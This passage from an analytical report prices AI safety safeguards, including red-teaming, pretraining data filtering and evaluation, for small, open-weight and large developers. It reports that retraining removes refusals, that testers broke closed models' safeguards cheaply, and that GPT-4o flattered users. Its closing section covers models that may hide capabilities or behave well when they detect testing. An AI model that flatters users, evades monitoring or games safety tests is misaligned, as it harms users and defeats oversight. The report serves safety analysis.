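| Monitoring for misuse | Nothing | The whole safeguard |

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that safety training is the only mitigation that keeps working once the weights are public. Further training can remove trained refusals, so even this protection may not last. A guard model published alongside the weights still helps people who choose to run it.

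Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't roll back the copies people have downloaded. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, describe an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It couldn't have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month, because the copies are on other people's machines.

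Testing before release is more valuable for an open-weight project because users have to install any later fix themselves. Suppose a $20,000 red-team exercise finds a fault that affects 10,000 users. A company that hosts the model can correct the fault for all of them, at a cost of $2 per user. If an open-weight project finds the fault after release and only a quarter of users install the corrected version, it spends $8 per protected user.

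Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, because the people the developer most wants to stop have a reason to remove the safeguards. A laboratory that pays experts to attack its classifiers can keep using the improved classifiers for as long as it serves the model. An open-weight project that spends the same amount on training its model to refuse harmful requests mostly delays misuse until someone removes the refusals.

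Ensembles, pessimism and held-out tests keep most of their value after release because they mainly prevent mistakes that hurt users with no reason to retrain the model, such as someone asking whether their grandmother can take ibuprofen. Spending on red-teaming against malicious users loses the most value, because those users may retrain the model.

Organisations that adapt the model have to test their own version, because further training can weaken its safeguards without anyone noticing. A clinic that trains the model on its own records, for example, might weaken the warnings about drug interactions. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 would cost the clinic about $3,000 at the usual price for human review.

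Safeguards on closed models, such as classifiers, can restrict access to a dangerous capability only until an open-weight model has it too. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated in April 2026 that the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that defenders have only a short time before today's leading hacking capabilities may be available without the same safeguards.

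### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

A model trained to refuse a question may still be able to answer it. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning the answer by removing text on the subject from the pretraining data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this for facts related to biological threats by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. For safety, they used a public test of fairly harmless facts as a stand-in for truly dangerous ones.

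The filter had two stages:

1. A keyword search looked for documents with at least two terms from a blocklist. About 92% of pretraining documents passed without further review.
2. A small classifier read the rest and decided which to remove.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the keyword search found. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it lowered the model's accuracy from 43% to 35%. On a harder version of the test, in which the model couldn't compare the options, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The average score on general tests fell only slightly, from 56.1% to 55.5%.

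The filtered models also resisted relearning the filtered-out knowledge for up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of related text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either, so a company adapting the model for ordinary purposes would be unlikely to undo the filter by accident.

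O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They expect the data to be a bigger obstacle than the computing, since the public test and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering didn't stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, helped. But no combination of defences worked when the testers both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also doesn't seem to prevent harmful tendencies, such as producing abuse or going along with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because tendencies, unlike technical facts, don't depend on a small set of documents.

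### What filtering costs

O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter used 0.83% as many operations as training the model. At the GPU speed and price assumed earlier, the training run would take about 22,000 GPU hours and cost $65,000, so the filter would cost about $540.

The rental bill would be higher. The filtering run occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 GPU hours, which would cost around $8,600 (13% of the training bill). This is probably because the expensive GPUs sit idle while the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. A developer could avoid much of this cost by running the search on cheaper machines first.

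Either figure is small for a developer already pretraining a model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $1.5 million, and a filter that used 0.83% as much compute would add about $12,500. A filter for a new subject would also need experts to decide what to remove. Their work could cost far more than the compute, judging by the $200,000 spent on the public test and its documents.

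But filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer that starts from someone else's model can't add it without training a new model. Training one is impossible for the small team and would take three quarters of the open-weight project's budget. Both would have to find a base model that someone else has trained on filtered data. O'Brien and colleagues have released such models for research, but they say the models aren't competitive with other open models of similar size.

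### Filters that last longer

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about a thirtieth of the compute.

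Recovering the lost performance took 13 times as much further training after filtering as after unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge a model has already learned. The filtered model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training. A model trained on data with whole documents removed did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

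The experiment also shows why filtering suits only some subjects. One filtered model described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A model that knew so little medicine couldn't warn anyone about warfarin. Filtering suits knowledge that almost no legitimate user needs, but not knowledge that is often useful and only occasionally dangerous. Casper and colleagues name hacking as a difficult case, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

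Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. If those steps are the same size as ordinary ones, this adds about 2% to pretraining compute. With a model of about a billion parameters, recovering the lost performance took 20 times as much further training as it did after filtering alone.

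Recovery took only 2.09 million tokens with suppression and 0.10 million with filtering alone, while the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood about 300 million. The results aren't directly comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and a much broader subject, and they measured how well the model predicted medical text, not how many questions it answered correctly. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that filtering will withstand 300 million tokens on other subjects.

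Results elsewhere are also mixed. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data made biological models worse at modelling those proteins without harming their performance on others. But Casper and colleagues cite a finding that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. They say it is hard to tell why filters succeed or fail because developers often don't report how much data they removed or how much compute they used.

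### What open-weight developers disclose

Casper and colleagues also reviewed what the developers of ten leading open-weight models reported. Six described some curation of their training data, and only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what the model could do after someone had tampered with it.

The table lists examples of practices that developers have described and the safeguard each most resembles. "Unknown" means the description doesn't show whether the developer used any of the four safeguards.

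| Model | What the developer has described | Closest safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Fixed rules, conventional reward models and generative reward models used together | Ensemble |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Testing by vetted security partners before the weights came out | Red-team set |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Testing after deliberate tampering | Red-team set |
| DeepSeek-V4 | A policy that grades responses itself, with rubrics and a small set of human annotations | Unknown |
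| Nemotron-Cascade 2 (NVIDIA) | Existing comparisons plus synthetic safety data | Unknown |
| Tülu 3 8B (Allen Institute for AI) | About 270,000 comparisons, mostly with AI labels | Unknown |

GLM-5's mixture counts as an ensemble only loosely, since Z.ai's description doesn't mention lowering a score when the judges disagree.

How much a developer says about safety depends more on who the developer is than on how many people use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) counted safety-related words in model cards, the documents that accompany released models. Cards from Meta and Google contained relatively many, and those from Alibaba's Qwen relatively few. Word counts are a crude measure, since the paper also found that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without describing any tests.

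If a model card doesn't list the failures the developer tested for, a small team choosing a base model has little information to guide its choice and has to pay for tests that someone may already have run.

### Weak safeguards and tight budgets

Government tests fill some of the gaps. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious requests for help with hacking, but none of ten longer tasks that involved developing exploits. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the test and less often than other Chinese models. The published attacks that CAISI tried all failed to hijack it when it worked as an agent, and it seemed to resist automated attacks for longer than other open-weight models did.

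CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, with only the safeguards in the weights. It tested the closed American models as the public gets them, including any classifiers their developers had added. The results fairly show what a user can get from each model, but they don't isolate the effect of post-training, because part of the difference comes from safeguards that can't be included in downloaded weights.

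Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, had similar problems. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, British and American government testers found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

A lack of money is a poor explanation for Z.ai's results. CAISI puts the company's 2025 revenue at $105 million and its market value in July 2026 at $65 billion. The 1,700 hours of expert attacks priced earlier at $236,000 would cost about 0.2% of that revenue. A company racing to train larger models has many other uses for its revenue. But Z.ai published no results on safeguards or agent security for GLM-5.2, even though basic tests of these are cheap, with just 30 items in CAISI's own set of malicious hacking requests.

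Safeguards vary just as much among closed developers with far more money. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested models from four of them under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but the testers broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, spending under $300 on each. Google, which makes Gemini, could easily have paid for stronger safeguards.

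EleutherAI, a research group that relied partly on donated GPUs, worked with the UK's AI Security Institute on the models trained on filtered data in *Deep Ignorance*. It published the models, the code and an account of where the method failed. Most wealthy developers have disclosed less about their own filters.

Above a certain size, weak safeguards seem to reflect how a developer chose to spend its money. But a team with $50,000 couldn't afford 1,700 expert hours, or even 400, however committed it was. The evidence that larger developers had a choice comes from a handful of companies, and none of these tests compares small closed developers with small open ones.

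### Does openness make safety cheaper overall?

One argument for releasing the weights is that many safety costs are fixed, so teams can share them. Suppose 100 small teams build on the same open-weight model. Running a separate $20,000 red-team exercise for each team would cost $2 million in total, but if one group attacked the base model and published the results, the total would be $20,000, or $200 per team.

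Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also bring in more testers, including universities, regulators and companies that use the model. Some research on what happens inside a model is possible only with direct access to its weights. Z.ai helped write the framework and has a stake in this argument, but other sources support it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* says that closed developers often adopt safety practices first developed on open models.

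Much of the research behind the figures in earlier sections also depended on open models. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, used an open Llama model to write their blocklist and adapted another open model as their classifier. A small team that downloads a reward model or public comparisons also benefits from work that others have released.

Each of the 100 teams still needs fresh judgements of its own version's answers, however much the teams share. Sharing therefore saves much more on tools and first drafts than on the final check.

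Outside testing can also shift a cost without reducing it. When CAISI tests GLM-5.2, taxpayers pay for work that Z.ai could have done, so the developer saves more than society does. The testing may still be good value, because an independent result is more credible and every user can read it.

It is harder to judge whether these savings outweigh the harm from misuse, which falls on people who had no say in the release. One approach counts only the marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what existing models and tools already allow. By that measure, a model slightly better than existing open ones adds little risk, and releasing it may bring in many more testers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over successive releases.

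A repair protects only the people who install it, even if it is free to download. Tse and colleagues say that the benefits of outside scrutiny depend on whether others have the skill and coordination to act on the findings. An open-weight project could make such action more likely by paying for some of the work itself, such as keeping a public list of known failures and telling the companies that host its model when a corrected version is ready. At $100 an hour, ten hours a week of an expert's time would cost $52,000 a year, which is less than 3% of the project's budget but slightly more than the small team's entire budget.

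## The total bill for a small team, an open project and a large laboratory

Applying all four safeguards to one release would take at least 24% of the small team's budget, 3% of the open-weight project's and 1% of the large laboratory's. More thorough versions would take 654%, 72% and 12%. These figures combine the quantities and prices from earlier sections with what developers have used in post-training.

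### What post-training has cost in practice

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research group, has published unusually detailed figures for its open Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s, including about nine days of post-training. It puts the rental cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per GPU hour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) also gives $2 as roughly the market rate in December 2025. At today's rate of $3, the same run would cost $4.1 million.

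Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured each stage separately. In the table, "Instruct" models answer directly and "Think" models reason at length first:

| Olmo 3 post-training | GPU hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct, final runs | 4,169 | $12,500 |
| 32B Instruct, final runs | 7,128 | $21,400 |
| 7B Think, final runs | 10,046 | $30,100 |
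| 32B Think, final runs | 96,561 | $290,000 |
| All models, including experiments and failed runs | 1.78 million | $5.3 million |

The first four rows leave out a round of training on demonstrations that the Think and Instruct models shared. With that round included, the final runs used 138,000 GPU hours, and the whole effort took about 13 times as much. For the demonstration stage alone, the team tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. Running all four would cost about $111,000 today. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated the total computing for a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run.

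Counting operations also badly underestimates the cost of reinforcement learning. The final run for the 7B Instruct model trained on about 679 million tokens. At ten operations per parameter for each token, that should take 33 GPU hours and cost $100, but it took 3,777 GPU hours and cost $11,300. GPUs are inefficient at generating responses, and Morrison and colleagues found that the GPUs updating the policy sat idle about 75% of the time, waiting for more responses. The $200 given earlier for a trial run with one value of λ is a minimum, and a real run could cost thousands.

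Runs on a few chips can be cheaper. *Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter model on eight A100s in 2,983 GPU hours, which would cost about $4,000 at the price Mills lists. *AlienLM* (2026) puts the cost of ordinary fine-tuning for an 8-billion-parameter model, with about 10 million tokens, at $100 to $150.

Data is harder to price. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million GPU hours on Frontier, an American supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data. Neither of the smaller developers could pay for that, but both can download the results, as well as the data, code and training recipe published with *Tulu 3* (2024). The Tulu 3 demonstration set has 939,344 examples, according to *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), and 110,983 of them come from three safety collections. At a dollar each, those safety examples would cost about $111,000.

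Staff could easily cost more than the computing. *Olmo 3* lists 30 core contributors. If each worked 2,000 hours a year at $100 an hour, they would cost $6 million a year, although many of them worked on pretraining. *Tulu 3* lists seven people who worked on training on demonstrations and five who worked on reinforcement learning, with some overlap.

Other open projects have published much less about post-training. The Swiss Apertus project used about 6 million GPU hours to pretrain its 70-billion-parameter model, according to *Apertus* (2025). Its successor was allocated 9 million GPU hours for the whole project, but *Apertus 1.5* (2026) itemises only about 2 million, all for continued pretraining. For SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) gives a pretraining total of 9.9 × 10²² operations, which would cost about $206,000.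 The usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token doubles both the total and the cost.

The large laboratories don't publish post-training budgets. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that expense for the first half of 2026, which comes to about $49 million a day. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs account for 10 to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies, so most of the rest goes to experiments.

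The three hypothetical budgets look low compared with these figures. The open-weight project's $2 million is less than half the cost of renting the computing for the Allen Institute's post-training, so the project would have to copy a published recipe and run few experiments of its own. The laboratory's $100 million would pay for two days of Anthropic's computing.

### The bill for each safeguard

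The low figures are for a modest version of each safeguard, in which several scoring heads share one reward model, an AI judge looks for rare failures, and programs carry out most of the attacks. The small team uses best-of-n, so it can choose λ without training runs. The high figures are for reinforcement learning against five full reward models, with people judging every test output and experts attacking the model for 1,700 hours.

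The held-out and red-team tests are the same size for every developer, because ruling out a given failure rate takes the same number of judgements whoever the developer is. Computing varies with the size of the model, which is 8 billion parameters for the small team and 32 billion for the open-weight project. The high figures for the laboratory assume that it uses ten times as much computing as the open-weight project, but that multiple is a guess.

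| Safeguard | Small team ($50,000) | Open-weight project ($2 million) | Large laboratory ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | $0–330 (0–0.7%) | $0–6,000 (0–0.3%) | $0–60,000 (0–0.06%) |
| Pessimism | $1,000–53,300 (2–107%) | $46,300–1.16 million (2.3–58%) | $1.15–11.5 million (1.2–12%) |
| Held-out set | $7,600–34,900 (15–70%) | $7,600–34,900 (0.4–1.7%) | $7,600–34,900 (0.01–0.03%) |
| Red-team set | $3,400–238,300 (7–477%) | $3,400–238,300 (0.2–12%) | $3,400–238,300 (0.003–0.2%) |
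| Total | $12,000–327,000 (24–654%) | $57,000–1.44 million (3–72%) | $1.16–11.8 million (1.2–12%) |

The small team's column works out as follows:

- **Ensemble, low:** extra heads on a shared trunk cost almost nothing.
- **Ensemble, high:** $200 to train four extra reward models + $130 to score 980,000 responses = $330.
- **Pessimism, low:** 5 values of λ × 200 judgements × $1 = $1,000.
- **Pessimism, high:** 4 extra training runs × 3,777 GPU hours × $3 = $45,324. Expert judgements add 5 × 200 × $8 = $8,000, for a total of $53,324.
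- **Held-out set, low:** 4,900 comparisons × $1 = $4,900. An AI judge reads 30,000 outputs for $300, and an expert checks the 300 it flags for $2,400. The total is $7,600.
- **Held-out set, high:** 4,900 comparisons × $1 + 30,000 judgements × $1 = $34,900.
- **Red-team set, low:** 100,000 automated attempts × 2 cents + 10 expert hours × $139 = $3,390.
- **Red-team set, high:** the same automated attempts + 1,700 expert hours × $139 = $238,300.

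The small team's low total of $12,000 covers training, labels and everything else except serving the model. Renting an H100 for a year to serve it adds about $26,000, which makes the bill harder to manage. A second release in the same year would mean spending most of the $12,000 again on new judgements.

Expert attackers account for 72% of the small team's high total. The open-weight project's largest expense is the four extra full-size training runs for choosing λ, at $288,000 each. The project can avoid most of that expense by choosing λ on a smaller model, as in its low figure. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer before applying it to the 32-billion-parameter one. That change alone reduces the project's high total from $1.44 million to about $333,000, or 17% of its budget. A value of λ chosen on a small model may not be the best for a large model,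 so the project would still need to test the result.

### How the bill changes

The next table recalculates the totals, as shares of each budget, after changing one assumption at a time:

| Change | Small team | Open-weight project | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24–654% | 2.9–72% | 1.2–12% |
| AI labels replace human ones | 12–569% | 2.6–70% | 1.2–12% |
| Human labels cost twice as much | 41–740% | 3.3–74% | 1.2–12% |
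| Tolerated failure rate falls tenfold | 73–1,194% | 4.1–85% | 1.2–12% |
| Staff time counted | 124–1,054% | 5.4–82% | 1.7–14% |

Using AI feedback halves the small team's low estimate, to about $6,100, but the team must still pay for an expert to check flagged outputs and for ten hours of expert attacks. The team also relies on an AI judge alone to decide whether the new policy is better than the old one, with no human labels to correct the judge's biases. In the high estimate, AI feedback saves little because most of the money goes to attackers and GPUs.

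If human labels cost twice as much, the small team's low total rises to about $20,000. The price could easily double, since a dollar per comparison is an estimate for fairly fast readers, and vendors' minimum contracts are far larger.

Lowering the tolerated failure rate from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 raises the number of test outputs needed to 300,000. An AI judge could read them for $3,000, but if it still flagged 1% of them, having the expert check those would cost $24,000. The small team's users would take about four years to ask that many questions, so most of the prompts would have to be synthetic.

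Nobody has published how many staff hours these safeguards take, so the last row is based on an assumed 500 to 2,000 hours at $100 an hour for the two smaller developers and ten times as many hours for the laboratory. On that assumption, even the modest package costs the small team more than its whole budget. A start-up paying market wages would have to use tools that someone else had already built and tested, but a team could manage without them if its members were volunteers or a university paid their salaries.

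The laboratory's share barely changes in any of these tests. Nearly all of its bill is for the compute used for λ, which it could also reduce by using smaller models.

### Cost, access and incentive

Asking what a developer would do with more money can help show why a safeguard is missing. A grant of $300,000 would buy the small team 1,700 hours of expert attacks and a test set judged entirely by people, so the team lacks these because they cost too much.

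Other gaps would remain for a while. Good attackers are scarce, data vendors may serve newcomers last, and a small service collects real questions slowly however rich its owner is. Training skill also takes time to acquire. Ettinger and colleagues say that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed than that of pretraining, so they had to find good settings by experiment. Published recipes help newcomers with the settings but not with unstable hardware, which stretched an 18-hour set of DPO runs over several days.

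A large laboratory has access problems of its own, since it may have no judge stronger than the model it wants to test.

An ensemble of reward models takes at most 0.3% of an open-weight project's budget and no scarce experts, so cost and access can't explain leaving it out. The developer may have too little reason to add one, or may have reasonably decided that it wouldn't help much, since reward models trained on the same comparisons share many of the same biases. Leaving out an ensemble is therefore weak evidence of neglect. Failing to publish any results on attacks is stronger evidence, because basic tests take few resources and their value isn't in much doubt.

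The largest companies can easily pay these invoices. The laboratory's high total of $11.8 million is less than Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in an average six hours. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion.

Delay is a much larger expense. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and as ruling out slowing frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. This is one commentator's reading of a document written for investors,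 but any leading company would face the same incentive.

### Who has to spend by law

Laws can change that incentive, but the main American ones apply mainly to large companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, impose their main duties only on frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework, and they must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

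California defines a frontier developer as one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have lighter duties, such as reporting critical incidents. Apertus's 70-billion-parameter model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, about 7% of that amount. Z.ai's models are among the leading open-weight ones, but its 2025 revenue of $105 million was well below the revenue threshold.

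Neither law sets a minimum number of expert hours or test outputs. A company has to describe what it does about catastrophic risks and then do it, so a vague framework could satisfy much of either law at little cost. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is about how much revenue Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and requires large frontier developers to pay for an independent audit every year from 2028.

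The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold by computing power instead of revenue. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The provider must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce the risks it finds. A small company above the threshold has the same basic duties as a large one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and €15 million is far more than the open-weight project's budget.

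The Act also calls for simpler ways for small and medium-sized companies to comply, and it exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. For an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, about ten times what the small team's whole $50,000 would buy.

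Under these laws, the small team and the open-weight project therefore mostly have no legal duty to adopt these four safeguards. Rules for particular uses, such as medical devices, may still apply to them. A health assistant that answers questions about warfarin could fall under such rules even if its developer is small.

### Whether a large budget buys assurance

The large laboratory can afford everything in the table, but that does not mean it knows its models are safe. The best outside evidence on whether it does comes from METR, an independent evaluator that has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments.

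In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

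The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions changed. Examples withheld from the public version made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a poor basis for safety, because Anthropic is spending billions of dollars to make its models more capable. The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. The report lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than the company believes. If a later model has them, the safety argument will have to rest on safeguards and alignment training, which METR doesn't think are strong enough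 to support it yet.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on much more non-public data. It covers a different danger, that AI systems could speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had found that the same section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion.

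More money wouldn't quickly solve this, because part of the problem is scientific. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer or only taught it to do well on them. The second outcome would be overoptimization, with the safety test in place of the reward model. A developer can guard against this with held-out tests when people can recognise a bad answer, as a pharmacist can with an answer about warfarin. Guarding against it is much harder when the model may behave well because it can tell that it is being tested.

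A large budget gives developers a much better chance of finding the failures they know how to count, but nobody can yet calculate that chance for a model that hides what it can do.
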